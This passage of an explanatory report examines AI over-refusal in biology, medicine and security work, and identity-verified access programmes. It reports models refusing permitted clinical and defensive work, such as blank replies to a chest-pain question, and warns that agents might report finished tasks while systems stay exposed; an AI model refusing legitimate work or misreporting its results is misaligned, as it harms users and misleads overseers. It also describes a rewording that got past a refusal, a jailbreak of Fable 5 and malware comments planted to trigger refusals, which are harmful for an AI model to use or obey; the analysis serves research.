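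But like BioTIER's, this score rewards a model for refusing requests that may be legitimate, such as designing a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which is how a researcher might begin work on a treatment. The team also wrote 15 requests with an explicit aim of increasing harm and no defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these and 3.8% of the benign requests, yet it scores 0.132 on the main measure because it refused only 17% of the dual-use ones. If dual-use research is mostly legitimate, Gemini served scientists better than its score suggests, though 15 requests are too few to establish whether it was also safe.

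Stating the user's credentials did little to prevent refusals. In a smaller test with 36 of the requests and five models, Weidener and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use request.

### Why the results differ

The same model can look very different in BioTIER and RefusalBench, as the refusal rates on their harmless requests show.

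| Model | Harmless questions refused, BioTIER | Benign requests refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. BioTIER's harmless questions cover all of biology and are mostly short and conceptual. RefusalBench asks for working methods in protein design, a subject on which BioTIER has six harmless questions. A student with general questions would rarely see GPT-5.5 over-refuse, but a protein engineer would find most of their requests blocked. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

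Kimi K2.6's refusals are harder to explain. It was one of the more permissive models in BioTIER, where it refused fewer than 30% of even the risky questions, so it seems unlikely that the model itself refused 91.5% of requests about harmless human proteins. Weidener and colleagues reached many of the models through intermediary services, and they warn, in discussing Anthropic, that their rates reflect the whole route to a model, including filters. Something on that route may have blocked the requests to Kimi. Until someone repeats the test, the top of the 0.1% to 94.6% range is better treated as a result for one deployment in May 2026 than for Kimi in general.

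Filters explain part of the pattern for other models too. Of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals in RefusalBench, 99.8% gave safety policy as the reason, which looks more like a standard block than a response tailored to each request. The Opus 5.5 results suggest that a company can adjust such a filter in days. Anthropic has released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 since the version that did so badly in RefusalBench, so the exact rates are already out of date. Refusals are still concentrated in pathogen work and protein design, since Anthropic continues to route much of that work away from Fable 5.2.

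None of these rates directly measures the harm over-refusal does in the real world, which Marshall and colleagues leave to future work. They also found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 risky questions, so a scientist whom Claude refuses can often get an answer from another model, including an open-weight one. Her loss, as with a fallback, is the difference in quality between the two answers, plus the time it takes to switch.

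### Medicine and public health

Few studies measure over-refusal in medicine, and hardly any measure it in public health. Most of the available studies use invented conversations or test questions, and none followed clinicians at work or recorded how a refusal affected a patient's care.

Refusals seem to be rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%), so they probably affected users with fewer alternatives in their own language. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which gave models false medical evidence to see whether they would follow it, reports no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers, even to potentially hazardous questions, so under-refusal is the greater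 worry in that setting.

More recent models with stricter safeguards did refuse some clinical work. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from a larger set published by OpenAI. Eighteen models refused none of them, Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), and Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%). In each case the user would have received an empty reply.

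All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned Alzheimer's disease. In one, a geriatric psychiatrist asked whether the evidence for a new protein marker was strong enough for standard practice. In another, a physician asked whether certain RNA markers could reliably detect the disease before symptoms appear. Both questions are about how far to trust a test, and answering them seems unlikely to help anyone cause harm. Only 41 of the conversations were about memory and cognition, so Fable 5 refused about 7% of them. Flathers and colleagues published in August, the same month Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules, so these refusals may reflect the older, broader block.

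Opus 5's refusals were stranger. It gave no reply to a psychiatrist who wanted a template for an evaluation note, to a request to correct the grammar of a note about a patient's memory loss, or to a man who asked whether his recurring chest pains were stress or a reason to see a doctor. Most of these failures would delay a clinician by a few minutes, but an empty reply about chest pain could seriously harm a patient. Leaving out the ten refusals raised Opus 5's overall score only from 0.620 to 0.631, so a hospital comparing models by their average scores would hardly notice them.

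Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful health requests as harmless ones, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven automated moderators rated safe. Of the hardest thousand or so, GPT-5 refused 66.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1%. The hardest prompts were those that ten or more of the study's 30 models had refused, so these are not everyday rates. Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable, because a prompt could be included even if three moderators rated it harmful.

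Opus 4.1 refused 83.5% of the hard prompts related to biological and chemical harm, but 36.6% of those related to self-harm. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 20.7% of the biological and chemical prompts and 39.4% of the self-harm prompts. Developers are evidently cautious about different subjects, so a clinician asking about poisoning might do better with one company's model and a psychiatrist with another's.

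*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions to a robot that assists patients, and that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Because the instructions were for controlling a robot, these rates are weak evidence about access to medical knowledge.

For public health, the best evidence is a handful of questions inside other tests. Opus 4.7 consistently refused two of BioTIER's six harmless questions on epidemiology. It also refused one of six on symptoms, vaccines and treatments. Flathers and colleagues found another example by accident while using Claude Opus 4.8 to sort conversations by topic before their main test. One user had asked for the best preventive treatment during an anthrax outbreak in rural Mongolia. Opus 4.8 repeatedly refused to process the question, although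 its only task was to decide whether the conversation was about mental health.

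## What refusals cost security defenders

Much of the work of defending a computer system involves doing what an attacker would do, under controlled conditions. Malware analysts have to work out how a malicious program hides and contacts its operators. Penetration testers break into a network with the owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do.

Fixing a bug can require attacking the software. InternetUA reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A tester can build an exploit, which is a working attack on the flaw, to learn how much damage it allows and how urgently it needs a patch. The tester can later use the exploit to check that the patch works.

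Linder and colleagues rate requests like these by how much of an attack the model would carry out. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities is a small part of an attack. Writing exploits for the flaws it finds is the main technical part, and a model that also runs them against targets found on the internet has carried out nearly all of the attack. Anley's check requires the exploit, so a defender whose model will only scan has a list of suspected flaws and no proof that any of them matter.

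### The Defensive Refusal Bias study

The best-known measurement of this problem is a March 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI. They analysed 2,390 conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Each conversation was one request and one reply, and the replies came from three models released in 2024. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the request or gave only generic guidance.

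By that standard the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rates varied much more by type of request than by model.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
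| With offensive terms | 30.5% |
| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

The offensive terms were 11 words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The statements of authorisation included phrases such as "blue team" (the usual name for the defending side) and the name of the competition.

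Surprisingly, students who said their work was authorised were refused more often. When Campbell and colleagues had the refused requests rewritten to leave out the authorisation but keep the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make false ones, or that such a claim alerts the model to a sensitive request.

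In one example, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it gave a complete answer when a reworded request described a "challenge" to "enhance our skills". The new wording made the tool no safer, though the refusal was understandable because a real intruder could use the same tool.

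### Problems with the study

The study shows that student defenders met refusals fairly often. It is less convincing about the causes, partly because some of the groups were small. Judging by the published percentages, only about 120 conversations contained an offensive term and about 130 stated authorisation. Requests with both had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but there were only about ten of them, of which about five were refused.

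The main comparisons are also between different requests. Students may have mentioned the competition mostly when asking for something that sounded bad, like the password tool, and the model might have refused those requests even without the mention. The rewriting experiment gives better evidence of the cause, but models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the refused requests might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. Campbell and colleagues don't describe resubmitting unchanged requests for comparison.

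The researchers identified refusals by searching the replies for certain phrases, such as "potentially malicious". A good malware analysis might well contain that phrase, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may be too high.

Three of the researchers read 200 replies and counted 35% as refusals, while the phrase search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but the search also missed some refusals. Their agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals, and that about 5 of the 100 unflagged replies were. Unflagged replies are far more common in the full set, so the two kinds of error could roughly cancel out. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% may therefore be about right, even though many individual labels are wrong.

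Vocabulary probably affects refusals less than the headline comparison suggests. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of offensive terms or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful ones, so deleting a few alarming words would not always have prevented a refusal.

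### Tests from later in 2026

Later tests found fewer outright refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran 400 simulated penetration tests with four models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. The prompts described the work as authorised, and the software could repeat this once if a model initially objected. No model kept refusing after the reminder. This helps legitimate penetration testers, but it is also worrying because an intruder can make the same claim.

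An earlier draft of that paper reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The figure was withdrawn because the supposed refusals were failures of Anthropic's overloaded servers. Any test that counts a missing reply as a refusal could produce the same error, and a defender could likewise blame the safeguards for an outage.

A model can also answer a question but be less useful, which a refusal rate would not show. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared ordinary models with altered copies that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Both usually answered questions about vulnerabilities. The ordinary models were often better at simple diagnosis when the request used neutral wording, but the altered copies caught up when the request was openly about security or required a working repair.

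David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, made a similar comparison with agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. They gave the agents 30 small tasks, such as finding a planted flaw or checking that a patch worked. Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 1 of 150 runs, while a copy that outsiders had altered to remove its restrictions succeeded in 21.

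Neither version refused anything, so refusals don't explain that gap. The altered Gemma was also better at ordinary programming, so the alteration may have changed its general ability. An altered copy of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, did slightly worse than the original. An altered Llama 3.1 did much worse, failing all 150 runs, mostly because it could not use the tools properly. Telling the original Gemma that the work was authorised did not help. In a smaller test of three wordings, it failed all 50 runs with each. For small open-weight models, lack of skill seems to be a bigger obstacle than refusal.

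David and Gervais ran their models locally, without the separate classifiers that block many biology requests. Defenders who use Anthropic's most capable public models can be blocked by such classifiers as well as refused by the model itself.

### Coding and debugging under Anthropic's safeguards

Security precautions need not interfere with ordinary programming. *SkillShield* (2026), which tests written security instructions for coding assistants, gave six models 731 harmless programming tasks. Under five existing defences, the models refused none of the tasks on safety grounds. Under SkillShield's own instructions, they refused an average of 0.11% to 0.14% of tasks when the instructions mostly named specific dangerous commands. Instructions that stated broader principles drawn from past failures resembled more of the harmless work, and average refusals rose to as much as 1.49%.

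Users' accounts suggest that Anthropic's classifiers have interrupted more than that. The company added real-time cyber classifiers to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That month, Graham Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The system blocked the question, he writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026). AppSec Santa (2026) reports that questions about a worm that was stealing credentials from Claude Code users were also blocked. They included which files the worm searched and where it sent the data, which a victim would urgently want to know.

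When Fable 5 appeared in June, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that it passed his routine incident response and forensic work to the weaker Opus 4.8, he told the trade publication CSO in an article carried by longform.social. Anthropic said at launch that such fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so wrongful ones must have been rarer. But someone like Lee, whose sessions are nearly all about security, could meet fallbacks constantly.

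Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This jailbreak led to the US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the technique unlocked as routine defensive work, and reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless tightened its safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

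By Anthropic's account, programmers lost some legitimate help when it blocked something that older models could already do. Anthropic was working with the government to get its model back on the market, so the danger of this technique was probably not the company's only consideration.

Anthropic's published list of cyber activities classifies debugging, log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so a block on any of them is probably a false positive. The next category, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this category but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

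Anthropic relaxed some of this in September with Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives, which Digital Pakistan gives as a rate per session. Anthropic attributes the reduction partly to letting Fable 5.1 discover vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Some of the reduction therefore came from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

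The figure also has no stated baseline. If Fable 5 had wrongly interrupted one session in ten, Fable 5.1 would interrupt one in 25, which a programmer would still notice. In Anthropic's test on real defensive coding requests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A security team might get more done with one of those less capable models. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a cyber request, the request usually goes to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks Fable is no better than Opus 4.8 at the cyber tasks it tested.

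The permission to find flaws covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to have only the binary. But a hospital that wants to check a program it has bought usually has only the binary too.

The ban on exploits is better justified, because attackers can turn a public vulnerability report or a new patch into a working attack. But it also prevents the check that Anley considers essential. Anthropic offers its enterprise customers some help through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code and suggest patches for a person to review.

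Reverse engineering is listed as benign, yet Anthropic's help page from autumn 2026 warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, and suggests that professionals apply for verified access. Even approved users may have permitted work blocked. InternetUA also reports complaints that the model can fully answer a verified user's request one day and refuse the same request the next, which makes it hard to build a procedure around the model.

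### Refusals inside automated defence

A person whose request is blocked can reword it, try another model or do the job by hand. The message Helton received when he was blocked included instructions to press the escape key twice and edit his last message, or to start a new session, along with a command for switching models. An agent that handles security alerts overnight may have nobody available to do any of this.

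Campbell and colleagues consider an agent that must detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the damaged system. These are among the tasks their three models refused most. They warn that an agent might fail silently and report that it had finished while the system was still exposed. They tested no agents, so this argument extrapolates from their data on single requests. A careful developer could program the agent to switch models or call for help, but would have to plan for refusals in advance. During an attack, the delay caused by a refusal may matter as much as the lost answer. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an article for the security research group Cisco Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper incident response in real time.

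Agents also usually have a standing instruction that describes their role, such as "you are a security agent authorized to analyze threats". Campbell and colleagues fear that this could trigger refusals, as mentioning authorisation seemed to do for the students. This is less of a worry for newer models, because there were no lasting refusals in the later penetration tests when the work was framed as authorised.

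Attackers can also cause a refusal on purpose. Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (August 2026) describes a malicious script that contained a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. The request was in a comment, text that a computer ignores when it runs the script. A human analyst would skip the comment too, but a model asked to analyse the script would read it and might refuse to go on. ESET, the security company that named the technique, observes in *GuardBreaker* that such a refusal could work in the attackers' favour.

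According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), the script came from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and was meant to download another malicious program. Public reports name no security product that the trick has defeated, so they show that attackers are trying it, but not yet that it works. The danger depends on what the surrounding software does after a refusal. If it treats an unanalysed file as clean, the attacker gets through.

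BugsToday recommends that a refusal always lead to further investigation and never to approval. A refusal may even be useful, because a script that mentions nuclear weapons for no reason is itself suspicious. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly suggests that a triggered safeguard can point defenders to a problem worth acting on. But under BugsToday's policy, every wrongful refusal would send a harmless file to a human analyst, so the policy would be practical only if the model rarely refused ordinary work.

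## How verified users get fewer restrictions

A vaccine designer and an attacker may send the same request, so a developer can check who the user is outside the conversation, for example by verifying a passport or a university post. The developer then records the result on the user's account and relaxes some of its safeguards. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both doing this for security professionals and, more cautiously, for biologists.

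### The access-control proposal

Wybitul described the general design in 2025, borrowing from computer access controls, which check a user's permissions before opening a file. The developer first divides sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk. Existing rules, such as laboratory biosafety levels, are a starting point, but they mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Wybitul would have experts divide these categories into smaller pieces of knowledge. Handling a dangerous pathogen, for example, might involve knowing how to obtain, culture and purify it, and how to run the specialised equipment. The experts would judge how often each piece serves harmless or harmful work and rate it accordingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent in chemistry, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

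The developer then chooses which credential users need for each category. For moderately risky material, such as protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, Wybitul suggests an identity check by a commercial service, at a one-off cost of less than $2 per user. The check is meant to deter people who don't want their name attached to a request and to leave a record for investigators if something goes wrong, but it proves little about a user's competence or aims. For riskier material, the developer could ask for a credential that already exists in the field, such as government certification to handle dangerous pathogens.

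As the model generates an answer, the system identifies the answer's category and checks whether the user holds the matching credential. Classifiers like those that already guard Fable could identify the category, but a classifier is sometimes weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. The developer could also keep a separate model for each group of users, which is robust but might mean maintaining dozens of models. A third option is to confine restricted knowledge to expert modules, which are small parts of one model that an outside mechanism can monitor.

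Under Wybitul's proposal, the response to an unauthorised request depends on how confident the system is that the answer belongs to a restricted category. If it is confident, it refuses and names the credential the user would need. If it is unsure, it can let the model answer while keeping fuller logs and giving the reply an extra safety review before the user sees it. For an honest user this is better than a single threshold, because a doubtful classification delays the answer instead of blocking it. But Wybitul did not build the system, and nobody had tested these ways of sorting answers by risk category when the proposal appeared.

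### Whether optional verification can hurt legitimate users

Wybitul concludes that access controls can be a strict improvement for people who suffer from over-refusal. If a developer already refuses a request for everyone and then starts answering it for users who pass a check, those users gain an answer and everyone else gets the same refusal as before.

A verification programme reduces restrictions only if the developer would have refused the same requests without it. Once professionals can get access through verification, a company has less reason to fix an overly broad filter and may even tighten it. People who can't or won't verify would then lose answers because of the programme. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents a strict public model and a looser verified one as parts of the same policy, and acknowledges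 that the public safeguards block most cyber work. But the company had relaxed those safeguards for vulnerability discovery only a month earlier, so it hasn't simply pushed everyone towards verification.

Wybitul also discusses a second use of access controls, which does burden legitimate users. A developer could require a credential for questions that the model now answers freely, to stop attackers who break a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. To estimate the burden, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. A keyword search of conversation topics suggested that this system would have affected only 0.85% of conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai.

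That estimate is reassuring for most people but is a poor guide to the experience of a microbiologist, who might need verification for nearly everything. Wybitul accepts that even a perfect system of this kind reduces usefulness, and the no-worse-off argument does not apply to that loss.

The argument also depends on verification keeping misusers out. Otherwise, legitimate users gain at the expense of safety. Wybitul asserts that developers can make the requirements strict enough "to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries", but does not test this claim. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 people ask the antibody question and one of them means harm. Suppose that 30% of honest users complete an identity check and the misuser has a 5% chance of passing it. For a specialist certificate, suppose that 5% of honest users complete the check and the misuser has a 1% chance of passing.

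| Policy | Honest users answered | Misuser's chance of an answer | Honest answers per expected dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,999 | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Identity check | about 3,000 | 5% | about 60,000 |
| Specialist certificate | about 500 | 1% | about 50,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0% | none given |

If a share *p* of honest users and a share *q* of misusers pass the check, verification multiplies the ratio of honest to dangerous answers by *p*/*q*. In this example, the identity check multiplies it by six and the certificate by five. The certificate is the stricter check and allows fewer dangerous answers, so it would be the right choice if a single dangerous answer could be catastrophic. But compared with the identity check, it reduces honest answers by a larger proportion than dangerous ones. Either check is slightly less safe than refusing everyone, so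 Wybitul's claim that safety need not suffer is only approximately true, and only when *q* is very small.

*q* surely depends on the misuser. A lone amateur who fears being traced may give up when asked for a passport. A well-resourced group, which Anthropic said it feared when it blocked most biology in June, could register a company or recruit someone with genuine documents. If misusers pass as often as honest users do, *p*/*q* is 1 and the check only reduces the number of people who get an answer.

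### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could join Trusted Access, which loosened the classifiers for work such as malware analysis, reverse engineering of compiled programs, and checking that patches work. A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure, could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for penetration testing and similar jobs.

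OpenAI illustrates the levels with a real flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites are built on. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. Chris Anley considers a similar check almost unavoidable, and a verified defender can run this one without needing the most permissive level.

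The next request is to use the exploit to run a command on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offers advice on upgrading instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tests it on a local server. The request includes the site's address but no evidence that the user is authorized to attack it, so GPT-5.5-Cyber's compliance depends on OpenAI's prior vetting.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every security test. Defenders whose requests already go through with Trusted Access therefore have little to gain from it, and OpenAI recommends switching to it only when authorised work is still refused.

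Trusted Access still blocks credential theft, stealth, persistence, deploying malware, and exploiting other people's systems. But OpenAI allows malware analysis, so the reboot question is ambiguous even when a verified defender asks it.

OpenAI also requires verified users to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a login. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on Advanced Account Security, while organisations can instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. GPT-5.5-Cyber comes with stronger verification, monitoring for misuse, and limits on approved uses.

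OpenAI's announcement gives no enrolment figures, renewal date or expected waiting time. The company now has newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The May terms are therefore better evidence of how the scheme works than of exactly what a verified user can do today.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes much fuller terms. For about six months it ran both Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and an earlier Cyber Verification Program, which offered one level of access to other models. On 6 October 2026 it launched a programme with three tiers. Anthropic summarises the terms as follows.

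| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
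| Target waiting time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, so an independent bug hunter with a paid plan can apply for access to a family of models that Anthropic first offered only to selected organisations.

To get Defense Access, an individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work and accept the terms. An organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key lets a program use the model, so anyone who steals one can pose as the customer. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

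These checks establish who the applicant is and give some evidence of careful security, but they rely on the applicant's own account of the work. Red Team Access requires evidence that is harder to fake. An established testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference, report or contract from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

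In-house teams must show that their organisation has a real security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every organisation at this level must also attest to background checks and to using devices it controls. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and the applicant must list what it can't do with Red Team Access.

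Approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and systems, plus independent bug hunting. A penetration-testing firm tests other people's systems, so once approved for its tier, it needs a further approval for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on each service in about a week. Usually, the firm's staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

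Anthropic also considers what an organisation does and whom it serves. It is more cautious about applicants that work mainly for military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and about places where someone could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access. A genuine defender could therefore pass every identity check and still be refused. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, and those who qualify only for a lower tier can use that tier in the meantime.

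Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline by overloading it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval doesn't change the safeguards for other fields, so a hospital's security team gets no extra help with biology.

Verified users accept more monitoring in return. The programme requires Anthropic to keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default staff may review conversations that its automated systems flag. The standard retention period for Mythos is 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it, and Anthropic plans a system that would let others store the data on infrastructure they control. Without either option, a defender investigating a breach may have to choose between using the model and keeping a client's records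 away from another company. Wybitul warns more generally that any system that links real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

Anthropic sets no fixed renewal date in these terms, but it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, even by accident, every workspace in its Console account loses access until it is back within the limit. A team that runs automated defence on these models would need to track its user count carefully.

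Waiting times seem to be improving for the lowest tier, Defense Access. In an earlier version of the terms, also from October, Anthropic promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. The current target is two days. Anthropic says high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but it does not give the number of applicants or approvals. The nearest published figure is for Glasswing, which Anthropic extended to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries before it created the tiers.

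### Programmes for life scientists

Programmes for biologists are newer, and their public terms are much less detailed. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the model still blocks material associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI monitors closely for abuse.

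OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme could help the vaccine designer if her university has an agreement and OpenAI selects the university. Otherwise, she cannot apply on her own, however qualified she is.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another route to access, in this case to GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences. OpenAI pays for access and provides support for developers building defences against biological threats, such as systems for early detection, epidemic modelling or screening. Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and companies worldwide may apply if their project has a clear public benefit. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can request access separately for approved public-health and biodefense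 work.

The first partners are large institutions. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens altered enzymes for use in treatments and in studying new threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is also getting access for its effort to produce vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

OpenAI selects projects for Rosalind Biodefense, much as a grant scheme would, so it learns something about applicants' purposes that an identity check would not show. This suits a team with a defined defensive product, but a virologist following up an unexpected result may have no such project to propose. OpenAI's announcement leaves out what documents applicants must provide, how often it reviews them, and which dual-use answers approval unlocks.

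Anthropic did not lift its biology restrictions for scientists just because it had verified them. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, the scientist leading a laboratory (the principal investigator) could verify that position and then add the rest of the lab to a research plan. But biologists and chemists on the plan still had to use Opus models instead of Fable, which would continue to block professional biology. Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a separate programme, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos.

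When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon". So for nearly three months after Fable's June launch, most professional biologists could not apply to have its biology block lifted. The no-worse-off argument depends on users being able to get a credential, and therefore did not apply to those biologists during that time. The planned programme has since become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has standard and high-risk authorisations, and researchers can now apply through it for Mythos 5.2.

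How much a verified scientist gains depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and it attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. The difference of 0.7 percentage points suggests that many researchers could do without verification. Verification should matter most in protein design, which Fable restricts. Mythos scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, but Anthropic gives no Fable score for comparison.

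### Matching the checks to the tool

Many biological AI tools don't answer questions in words. A protein model, for instance, may take in one amino acid sequence and produce another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, covers these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework assigns tools different risk levels and proposes tiers of access, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

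Under NTI's approach, a developer can check a user before giving access to a tool, whereas Wybitul's system also has to classify every answer. Checking users first seems sensible when the output is hard to classify, because a protein sequence contains no warning words and a general-purpose filter may not recognise a toxin. It also avoids interrupting approved users halfway through a long job.

The drawback is that a tool can have both harmless and dangerous uses. A chemist who wants a high-risk protein tool to design a laundry detergent enzyme would need the same clearance as someone studying a toxin, even though Wybitul's categories might allow the detergent work. Developers can combine the two methods, as OpenAI does by giving its most permissive cyber model only to selected users and limiting what they may use it for.

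### What a credential cannot show

OpenAI says that to give wider access, it needs more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. An identity check addresses only the first. A penetration tester with an excellent record can still attack a company that never hired a tester, and the requests may look exactly like those from a paid job. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that they have permission for each test, but it is still relying on the team's word.

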